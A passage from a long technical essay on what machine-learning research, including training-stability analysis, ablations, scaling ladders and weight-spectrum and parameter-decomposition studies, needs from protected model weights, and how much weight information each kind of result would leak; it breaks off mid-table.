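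Most of these repairs required new code that could read or rewrite the full training state, though none required anyone to look at individual weights. Tinker's published calls would not have been enough, because they include no way to edit the optimizer state or load old weights into a new architecture. An enclave could run the repairs, but each would have to wait for review while the cluster sat idle or trained a failing model. Approving a list of repairs in advance would help only if the list included the right one. Marin's earlier, smaller model had trained stably without QK-Norm, so adding it might not have been on the list.

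Some spikes have simpler causes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to stretches of data with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. A researcher can find that kind of fault from the loss curve and the training data. But bad data can't explain every spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes. The state of the model also matters, and one way to study it is to measure the curvature of the loss.

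### Measuring sharpness

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights. The Hessian, $H$, describes how that slope changes as the weights move. For a model with $n$ weights, it is an $n \times n$ table whose entries are

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}$$

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of this table, written $\lambda_{\max}$. It measures the curvature of the loss in the direction where the loss curves upward most steeply. A trillion-parameter model's Hessian would have $10^{24}$ entries, far too many to store. Fortunately, a researcher can multiply the Hessian by a direction $v$ (here a list of $n$ numbers, not Adam's average) without building the table:

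$$Hv = \nabla(\nabla L \cdot v)$$

The program computes the gradient, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of $v$, and adds up the results. It then differentiates that sum with respect to all the weights. Since $v$ is constant, entry $i$ of the answer is $\sum_j H_{ij}v_j$, so the answer is $Hv$, the product the researcher wanted.

To find the sharpness, the program starts with a random direction $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of $v$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so $v$ gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. The estimate is then $v^\top H v$. The Lanczos method needs fewer multiplications because it combines information from all the earlier ones.

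A toy problem from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) is small enough to do by hand. It has two weights and the loss $L = (w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, which is zero wherever $w_1w_2 = 1$. Take the point $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 0.5$ and the starting direction $v = (1, 0)$. Then $\nabla L \cdot v = (w_1w_2-1)w_2$, and differentiating again gives

$$Hv = (w_2^2,\; 2w_1w_2-1) = (0.25,\; 1)$$

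Multiplying by $H$ again gives $(1.0625,\; 4.25)$, which is exactly 4.25 times the previous vector. The sharpness is 4.25.

For a large model, the program has to read every weight for each product and keep $v$ in memory. With a trillion parameters at 32 bits, $v$ alone takes up 4 TB, while the result the researcher wants takes up 4 bytes.

That result matters because it limits how large a training step can be. Near a minimum, suppose the weights are off by a distance $e$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the error to

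$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,e$$

The error stays bounded if $|1-\eta\lambda| \le 1$, which for positive curvature means $\lambda \le 2/\eta$. In the toy problem, a step size of 0.4 multiplies the error by −0.7, so it shrinks. A step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −1.125, so the weights jump across the valley and land a little further from the minimum each time.

The threshold is exact only for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, no momentum and a gradient computed on all the data at once, and only where the loss is locally quadratic with no downward curvature. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested it on real neural networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). The sharpness tended to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there while the loss kept falling over longer periods, behavior they called the edge of stability.

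Language models use Adam, usually with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive a threshold for that case:

$$\lambda_{\max}^{PH} = \left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight decay strength, and $\lambda_{\max}^{PH}$ is the sharpness after rescaling the Hessian the way Adam rescales the gradient. With the K2 model's settings ($\eta = 0.00014$, $\gamma = 0.073$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$), the threshold is about 271,000, compared with about 14,300 for plain gradient descent. Computing the rescaled sharpness requires Adam's second running average as well as the weights, so a checkpoint without its optimizer state isn't enough.

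Kalra and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also found a measurement that takes less compute. Hessian products often don't work with the fast attention code used in training, because that code doesn't compute second derivatives, and finding the top eigenvalue can take hundreds of products. They instead take the update that the optimizer is about to make and find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which it would raise the loss. They call $2/\eta_c$ the critical sharpness. Finding it usually takes five or six forward passes and no gradients beyond the one that training already computes. Critical sharpness measures curvature along the update instead of in the direction where curvature is greatest, so it can differ from the sharpness, but the two followed similar trends in their tests.

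They applied this to public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a model from the nonprofit Ai2. Critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the shrinking step size raised the threshold. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. From each checkpoint, they simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss and looked for the step size at which the simulation diverged. That step size was often close to the one used in the actual run, but not when the actual step size or the batch size was small enough.

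A run that crosses its stability threshold can spike, as the toy problem shows. Adam can cause a spike when gradients suddenly grow, because its average of their squares takes a few steps to catch up. *COPUS* (2026) gives this explanation for spikes that follow an increase in batch size. It is not yet known whether it explains most spikes in large pretraining runs. Finding out would require measuring sharpness just before many spikes, preferably on large models.

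### Logs and server-side functions

Most routine monitoring can continue without raw access. A training system that records 1,000 numbers at every step produces about 4 KB a step, or 1.8 GB over a run as long as K2's. RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour would allow 100 steps of records each hour, and a faster run could send averages instead. Critical sharpness takes little enough compute to include. A training step uses about as much compute as three runs of the model without gradients, so measuring critical sharpness every 100 steps would add roughly 2% to training compute.

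A broker could also offer a function that takes a checkpoint and a dataset and returns the sharpness as a single number. The service should choose the starting direction itself, because if researchers could submit any $v$ and receive the Hessian-vector product $Hv$, every call would return as many numbers as the model has weights. Even returning only $v^\top H v$ for chosen directions would let someone collect information about individual weights over many calls, which RAND's reviewers are supposed to prevent.

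Measuring critical sharpness might not require a new function. A researcher could save the state, compute a gradient, apply the update with a trial step size, measure the loss, then reload the state and repeat with a different step size. Tinker's basic calls support most of this, but Tinker trains only adapters, so the measurement would miss the curvature in the rest of the model. Together AI's service can train all the weights, so it would come closer to measuring the full model's curvature.

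The harder problem is that researchers keep changing what they want to measure. Cai and colleagues needed a simulation because random batches move the threshold away from the simple formula. Muon needs another definition, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) estimates it with a different search procedure. A function written for Adam may therefore be of little use to someone studying Muon. For that person, an enclave that accepts new programs is much more useful than a fixed menu of functions, even if each program takes a few days to approve.

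### Public checkpoint series

Researchers can avoid the protected model if their question is about language models in general. The research group EleutherAI made this practical in 2023 with Pythia, a family of models trained with one recipe and published with their intermediate checkpoints. Researchers used it to study how models memorize text and acquire abilities, according to Wiggers's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026). They still use it, but its models are weak by current standards. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, scores no better than chance on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and under 5% on grade-school mathematics, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a summary by the Korean PyTorch community.

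Ai2 released Olmicro as a modern replacement on November 30, 2026. It includes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, the data, code and logs, and training states that contain the optimizer's averages. With these, a researcher can restart a run from the middle or measure Adam's rescaled sharpness directly. For larger models, *Olmo 3* (2025) provides checkpoints from every training stage at up to 32 billion parameters, and K2-Horizon provides 68 for its 375-billion-parameter model.

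Researchers can do serious work with these releases without any access to a frontier lab. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, compares about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, three of them from Pythia, to test whether abilities appear in a consistent order. But a public series can't explain why the loss spiked in a lab's own run. The K2 Team's six models show how much runs can differ even under similar recipes. Four of them had nearly identical loss curves after rescaling, yet the 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks and the 3.7-billion-parameter model needed one.

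The spacing of saved checkpoints is another limitation. The spike near step 199,540 in the K2 run developed within about five steps, but the team's long-term checkpoints were usually 5,000 steps apart. Someone studying how the spike began would need either the short-lived checkpoint at step 199,500 or enough computing power to rerun thousands of steps of a very large model, and the spike might not recur in the rerun.

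### Questions nobody thought to log

During a later stage of training, the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 15 points on a mathematics test. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The loss showed no matching spike, so a log of loss values can't explain the drop. A researcher would want to read the bad checkpoint's answers to see whether the model had lost knowledge or had only begun to format its answers in a way that the test marked wrong. A broker that generates text from the checkpoint could allow this. To find out which layers had changed, the researcher would need a program that can read the weights of the bad checkpoint and its neighbours.

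New measurements create the same need years after a run ends. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) introduces a measure called fragility to distinguish checkpoints that look the same on an older test of what information a model's activations contain. Nobody could have logged fragility during the original training, but Ai2 had published OLMo checkpoints, including 37 from the first 36,000 steps of one model, so it could be measured afterwards in about six hours of computing on an ordinary Apple chip. Behind a broker, the same study would need stored checkpoints and permission to run a new program on them, but it would send out very little data.

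The OLMo-2 checkpoints that Kalra and colleagues used came without optimizer states, so they had to rebuild Adam's averages by running 100 steps without changing the weights, using batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones. They could still see the sharpness rising, but the smaller batches changed the stability threshold, so they couldn't tell how close the original run had been to it.

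A lab that expects such questions has to keep old checkpoints, preferably with their optimizer states. Saving one every 5,000 steps of the K2 run would produce 90 checkpoints, with 68 TB of 16-bit weights and about 410 TB of other training state. The early checkpoints are much weaker than the finished model, but the last few would be nearly as valuable to a thief, and the broker would have to protect them just as carefully.

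## Architecture ablations and small-scale substitutes

People who design the next model mostly need a fair comparison between two designs. They get it from an ablation, in which they train variants that differ in one component and compare the results. Each variant normally starts from random weights, so they need data, code and computing time, but no existing model, unlike people who study a particular training run and need its old checkpoints. The variants are usually small, and anyone can download better models for free, so a lab can let researchers hold the weights without much concern about theft.

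Moonshot, a Chinese lab, ran a typical ablation for its Kimi K2 model, which is unrelated to the K2 Team's model in the previous section. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the engineers chose the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compare the current token with earlier ones in their own way. They trained pairs of small models, one with as many heads per layer as it had layers and one with twice as many. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. In the full model, going from 64 heads to 128 would have added 83% to the computation needed to run it on a 128,000-token input, so they chose 64. They based the choice on a few loss curves and an estimate of this added computation, without using the weights of any frontier model.

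### Scaling ladders

An ablation like this is useful only if the architecture that does better at small scale also does better at large scale. Labs check this by repeating the comparison on increasingly large models.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, explains how one such ladder works. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. The ladder's models use between 300 million and 6 billion. They all have the same ratio of width to depth, and within an ablation they all train on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The team trains the current design at each size and fits a curve that predicts the loss from the amount of compute, $C$:

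$$L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. If a variant reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$, the team uses the curve to calculate how much compute the current design would have needed for the same loss. Dividing that by $C$ gives the variant's compute efficiency:

$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

A value of 1.2 means the current design would need 20% more compute. Reflection treats changes below 5% as noise. It also found that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little useful information.

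An example with invented numbers shows how a variant's advantage can disappear as compute grows. Let $C$ be compute in multiples of the smallest run. The current design's loss follows $L = 1.5 + C^{-0.1}$, and the variant's follows $L = 1.5 + 0.95\,C^{-0.095}$. The variant starts with a lower loss but improves slightly more slowly.

| Compute | Loss, current design | Loss, variant | Compute efficiency |
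|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.450 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.294 | 2.263 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.131 | 2.113 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.898 | 1.896 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 1.816 | 1.818 | 0.94 |

A researcher who tried only the smallest size would think the variant was a large improvement. One who tried the three smallest could see the advantage shrinking by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage is barely above Reflection's noise threshold at 10,000 and becomes a disadvantage at about 28,500. Real measurements are noisier than this. If the variant's loss at 100 were measured 0.003 too low, its efficiency there would appear to be 1.39, and the decline would look much slower.

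Small runs can also mislead because they might never repeat any data, while a large run goes through its best data several times. Reflection therefore shrinks the dataset for each smaller model so that the model repeats each source about as often as the final run will. Beam's final loss matched the prediction, and the recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude in compute.

Other teams have had less success. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and called those built from small models unreliable. In *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), predictions improved as the small models got closer in size to the target, while adding results from much smaller models did not seem to help. The most informative models on a ladder are also the ones most worth stealing, so a lab may have to protect the largest models even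 if it leaves the smallest open.

### Carrying settings to larger models

A design can also appear to get worse with size because the researcher chose the wrong learning rate, or step size, for the larger model. Trying many learning rates on a very large model costs too much, so labs find the best one on a small model and adjust it for the larger one using a set of rules, such as the well-known maximal update parametrization (µP).

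Consider one number in a layer's output, $h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$, where $d$ is the width of the layer. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, in a direction related to the input $x_i$. The $d$ small changes therefore tend to add up instead of canceling out:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \Delta w_i\, x_i \;\propto\; \eta\, d$$

In a layer twice as wide, the same learning rate changes the output twice as much. µP compensates by making the learning rate $\eta$ proportional to $1/d$ in the hidden layers, where $d$ is the width. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 512, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 8,192. The initial weights are random, so their contributions to the output partly cancel, and their typical size only has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

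Researchers have validated µP on ordinary transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it up to 10 billion, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Even at those sizes, it helps mainly early in training unless researchers also adjust the weight decay, according to evidence cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Reflection instead fitted its own formula for Beam, using many trial runs on the smaller models.

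In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, with ten other optimizers. The fastest, including Muon, process the gradient for a whole table of weights together instead of one entry at a time. They trained models with 0.1 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

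Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They derived µP rules for each optimizer and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. The speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and it vanished quickly when they scaled the settings incorrectly. The studies don't settle the question, partly because Wen and colleagues measured the 1.1 speedup on models trained with much more data per parameter than is usual in such tests. But anyone who sees an advantage shrink on a ladder has to check whether the settings caused it.

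None of this tuning requires a protected model. That supports Shlegeris's view that optimizer research can mostly use small models, although neither study tested models anywhere near frontier size.

### Failures that small models can miss

Moonshot used Muon to train a frontier-size model but ran into a problem with attention logits, the scores an attention head gives to pairs of tokens. The head computes each score by multiplying a list of numbers from one token (the query) by a list from the other (the key). It then converts the scores into proportions that determine how much it takes from each earlier token. If one logit is far larger than the rest, the head takes almost nothing from the other tokens.

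When Moonshot trained a mid-sized model (53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active) with plain Muon, its largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. *Kimi K2* notes that logits this large usually make training unstable and sometimes ruin a run. Moonshot couldn't use QK-Norm, which had fixed Marin's run, because Kimi K2 uses a compressed form of attention that never computes the full keys when the finished model runs, so its engineers invented QK-Clip. After each update, QK-Clip finds every head whose largest logit $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and, in ordinary attention, multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$. For example, if the threshold were 100 and a head's largest logit were 400, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights, bringing the logit back to 100.

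Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. During training, the largest logits rose to the cap of 100, then settled at lower values after about 30% of the run. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

It is less certain that size caused the problem. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports no such explosion in a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon, but that model normalized its attention, which could have prevented it. Whatever the cause, Moonshot found the fault on a model about one-twentieth the size of the final one. A ladder of model sizes is meant to catch faults this way, before the main run. A team that had tested only very small models might not have discovered it until then.

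A failure at DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, is more clearly connected to model size. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. A design called hyper-connections keeps several parallel lists and mixes them at each layer using a small learned table. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) used four lists in a model with 27 billion parameters. The loss jumped unexpectedly around training step 12,000, and the tables together could amplify a signal by up to 3,000 times.

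The amplification compounds with depth. The 27-billion-parameter model has 60 mixing steps, so an average increase of 14.3% at each would reach 3,000. The smallest model in the study has 24 steps, and the same increase would reach only 25. Training length also matters. By step 12,000 the large model had processed about 63 billion tokens, more than the smallest model's entire 39-billion-token run. Xie and colleagues show the instability only for the largest model, so they don't establish that smaller ones avoid it. They solved the problem by restricting each table to taking weighted averages, which kept the maximum amplification to about 1.6 and preserved the design's benefits.

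DeepSeek adopted this version for its next major model, according to *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), and still encountered instability at trillion-parameter scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links the loss spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. When a spike occurred, the training software rolled back a short way and temporarily chose experts using routing it had computed in advance. Like Marin's repairs, this required new code inside the training job.

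Researchers can also try to provoke such failures. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a stress test that combines 64 layers, 512 experts and ten times the normal learning rate. The test starts from random weights, but it is not small-scale, because the model has 230 billion parameters in total. A lab that runs tests like this may end up with another large model to protect.

### Ablations that start from a trained model

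The ladders support Shlegeris's claim for Redwood Research about small models, but only for designs trained from scratch. Labs also want to know how to change a model they already have, perhaps to make it cheaper to run.

| Experiment | What it reads | What it writes | Could a broker offer it as a fixed operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage data mixture | All weights, new data | A checkpoint of the same shape | Yes |
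| Dense model to mixture of experts | All weights | A larger checkpoint with a new router | Yes, for known methods |
| Removing layers | Weights, and the loss without each layer | A smaller checkpoint | Yes, for whole layers |
| New type of attention | Weights and attention inside each layer | A checkpoint with new components | Only for types it already supports |

Testing data mixtures is the easiest of these to broker, because the architecture stays the same. The researcher submits a list of datasets and their proportions, and the service continues training and returns a few test scores. Tinker's calls are nearly sufficient, although the service would have to train all the weights. The service might not need the old optimizer state, since Reflection reset Beam's at the start of each late training stage.

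Researchers can often use substitutes here too. For Beam's late-stage data, Reflection trained smaller models on an even mix of established data and data from the new source. Moonshot ran the kind of early-checkpoint experiment that Shlegeris had in mind, using an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 to test whether rewording text helps a model learn facts. The model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten reworded versions.

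A program can convert a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts by copying parts of each layer several times and adding a router to choose between the copies. The copies are identical at first, so the model's output doesn't change until further training makes them differ. Nvidia's training software includes this as a standard feature, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains, and it can also split the original parts into smaller experts. A broker could let the researcher choose the number and size of the experts. But the result depends on the starting checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) finds that copies from a model trained for a very long time have more difficulty specializing. A small substitute would need similarly long training to show this effect.

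To prune a model, a researcher can skip one layer at a time, measure the loss, delete the layers that matter least, and train the remaining model to recover. For a model with 100 layers, the first round produces 100 numbers, or 400 bytes. Even testing every pair of layers would produce only about 20 KB. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, which reviews more than 250 publications, lists compression among the uses that require weights. But a researcher who only wants to remove whole layers could use a broker that accepts a list of layers to skip. Someone inventing a new way to score individual weights would need to run new code where the weights are stored.

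A change to the type of attention is the hardest to offer in advance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek converted an existing model so that each token attends to only 2,048 selected earlier tokens. The engineers added an indexer to select the tokens, froze the rest of the model, and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to match the original attention. Then they switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The converted model performed about as well as the original and cost much less to run on long inputs.

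The indexer's loss depends on attention proportions inside every layer, so Tinker's method for custom losses wouldn't work. Sending those proportions out would be impractical because they take up about 17 GB per layer for a single 128,000-token sequence, at two bytes each. The calculation has to run next to the weights, and a broker can't have a function for it before someone has invented the indexer.

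Much of the development can still happen outside the weight enclave. *LatentIndex* (2026) tests a variation of the indexer on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open model, using the same two training stages. A lab's researchers could debug a new design on an open model like this and then submit the finished program to the enclave. If a fault appeared only in the protected model, they would still have to investigate it inside the enclave.

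## Analysing the parameters themselves

Most researchers study a finished model by giving it inputs and examining the outputs, but some study the weights directly. They want to know which layers learned little during training, what each part of a matrix does, or where the model stores memorized text. Their programs have to read the protected weights, and the results range in size from a single number to a file larger than the model.

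### Spectra of weight matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions $u_i$. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples any input along (1, 1) and leaves any input along (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

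To study the spectrum of a matrix, researchers ignore the directions and look at the squared singular values, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, which are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. In a large random matrix, like those at the start of training, these values stay within a limited range. In trained networks, some are far larger. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, argued that training itself creates this pattern and that it reflects a built-in protection against overfitting. The histogram of eigenvalues has a long tail that roughly follows a power law:

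$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $\alpha = 3$, about 1% of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times the tail's lower limit, $\lambda_{\min}$. With $\alpha = 2$, 10% are. If the tail contains $n$ eigenvalues, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) tested whether such numbers can predict a model's quality when its training and test data are unavailable. It analyzed hundreds of public models with a tool called WeightWatcher. One of its measures was the average of $\alpha \log \lambda_{\max}$ over a model's layers, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is a layer's largest eigenvalue. Across 19 image classifiers of one design, this measure explained 89% of the variation in reported test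 error, while the overall size of the weights explained 81%. Across six classifiers of another design, the largest eigenvalue explained 98% without $\alpha$ and 92% with it.

Other researchers have since used $\alpha$ to decide how much of each layer to prune and how fast to train it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that $\alpha$ has no bearing on how well a layer works. They trained 100 small networks to recognize digits, then returned one layer at a time to its random starting values. Resetting any one of three middle layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often moved $\alpha$ far outside the range of 2 to 6 that the theory associates with good training. They also put random numbers in place of single layers in two GPT-2 language models, with 127 million and 774 million parameters. This often did little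 harm, and the layer's new $\alpha$ had almost no correlation with the model's performance (−0.04 and −0.13). Digit networks trained with $\alpha$ fixed between 18 and 20 did about as well as those with $\alpha$ fixed between 2 and 6.

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-wrote, defends the approach with a different measure. The measure uses only the final layer and, in its simplest form, compares the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. Lower values should mean a better model. The rank correlation with test accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models of up to 397 billion. But with only six models, chance would produce correlations at least this strong about 18% and 10% of the time, respectively. Larger models in a family also tend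 to be better, so counting parameters might predict accuracy just as well. The measure did not work for vision transformers.

Both sides could be right about their own experiments. Normal training may produce a typical spectrum even if that spectrum doesn't make the model good. A lab that wants to prune a layer because of its $\alpha$ should therefore test the pruned model as well.

### From summary to copy

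Spectra are useful for showing how much of a matrix a result reveals. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights, the table shows the size of several descriptions of the matrix and how long each would take to transfer out at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour.

| Result | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law exponent | 4 bytes | Under a second |
| All singular values, 32 bits | 33 KB | 5 minutes |
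| Top 16 pairs of singular vectors, 16 bits | 0.5 MB | 1.3 hours |
| Top 1,024 pairs, 16 bits | 34 MB | 3.5 days |
| The matrix rounded to 4 bits | 34 MB | 3.5 days |
| The matrix at 16 bits | 134 MB | 14 days |
| All 8,192 pairs, 16 bits | 268 MB | 28 days |

Nobody can run the model from the singular values alone, because infinitely many matrices share them. A recipient who also has the top 16 pairs of singular vectors can build the closest approximation to the matrix that 16 pairs allow. Each further pair improves the approximation, and the full set of vectors and values reproduces the matrix, apart from rounding, so there is no sharp line between a summary and a copy. The first pairs are also among the most valuable. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which deleting the largest tenth of the singular values badly damaged text prediction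 and reasoning.

A trillion-parameter model has as many weights as 14,900 of these matrices. Their singular values would take up 0.49 GB, and the top 16 pairs of singular vectors for each matrix would take up 7.8 GB in total. The vectors are 0.4% of the model's size, so RAND's ceiling of 1% a year would allow their release, even though the recipient would have a rough version of every matrix. A lab could find out how much this reveals by putting the rough matrices into the model and testing it.

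A chart can also be a copy of the weights. For example, a grayscale heat map with one pixel per weight contains the weight matrix at 8-bit precision. Even a model's ordinary answers carry some information about its weights, and researchers have recovered part of a production model's parameters through its interface.

### Splitting the weights into working parts

The pieces from SVD depend only on the geometry of the matrix, so one piece may take part in several unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that each do one job. It assumes that a model uses only a few of them on any one input.

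*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then trains the components so that the few most important ones can reproduce the output alone. It also penalizes components that are more complicated than necessary. The method takes a lot of memory and compute because every component is as large as the whole model. For a trillion-parameter model, 1,000 components would take up 2 petabytes at 16 bits. The researcher also has to choose the number of active components beforehand, and the results are poor if that number is wrong.

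Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces much smaller. Each one reads a single direction $v_c$ and writes a single direction $u_c$, as in SVD, but the directions don't have to be at right angles and a matrix can have more pieces than it has rows. For every input $x$, a small network predicts the importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece, from 0 to 1. The program then rebuilds the matrix with some of the pieces shrunk:

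$$W'(x) = \sum_c m_c(x)\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c(x) \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\big(g_c(x),\,1\big)$$

A piece with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can randomly shrink by any amount. Training adjusts the pieces and their predicted importances so that the model's output stays the same despite the shrinking, and a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible. The pieces must also add up to the original matrix. The method found the correct parts in several toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

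In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stronger version of this method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Randomly shrinking the supposedly unneeded pieces can miss harmful combinations, so they added an adversary that searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. The model used only about 10,000 of these at all, and needed 205 on average at each token. Many pieces had recognizable functions, such as detecting an open bracket.

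Keeping only the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. The adversary also showed that some pieces labeled unneeded matter a great deal in combination. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

The pieces can still be useful for editing. The team changed the output of one piece so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, with the letter "o" for a mouth. The edit worked, but a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The team also acknowledges that it picked an easy case.

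The full decomposition is larger than the matrices it describes. Each piece consists of at least 1,536 numbers, so all 38,912 pieces contain at least about 60 million, while the original matrices contain 28 million. Anyone who exports all the pieces can add them up to get close copies of all 24 matrices. The team did not split the model's other 39 million weights, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. A list of 10,000 short labels, at 100 bytes each, would take only 1 MB, but a researcher has to examine the pieces and the text that activates them to write good labels.

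### Separating memorized text by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits weight matrices according to how much the loss curves when the weights change. The method has to rank all the directions in a matrix by curvature, whereas measuring sharpness, as studies of training do, requires only the direction of greatest curvature.

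Earlier work had associated memorized examples with high curvature. Merullo and colleagues argue that this association reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose 1,000 examples all use one direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each example, so its average is 1. Another direction helps the model recite a single passage and has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999 examples, so its average is 0.1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation and leave shared abilities mostly intact.

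To estimate the curvature, the program runs about 20 million tokens through the model. For each matrix it records the activations $a$ that enter and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and computes two averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $q_j$, and let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $G$, with eigenvalues $p_i$. The program rewrites the matrix in terms of these directions:

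$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx p_i q_j$$

The edit keeps the highest-curvature entries $C_{ij}$ that together account for a chosen share of the total, sets the rest to zero, and converts the result back into an ordinary matrix. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% of the curvature in selected matrices of three layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They compared the edit with one based on SVD and with an existing method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

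| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
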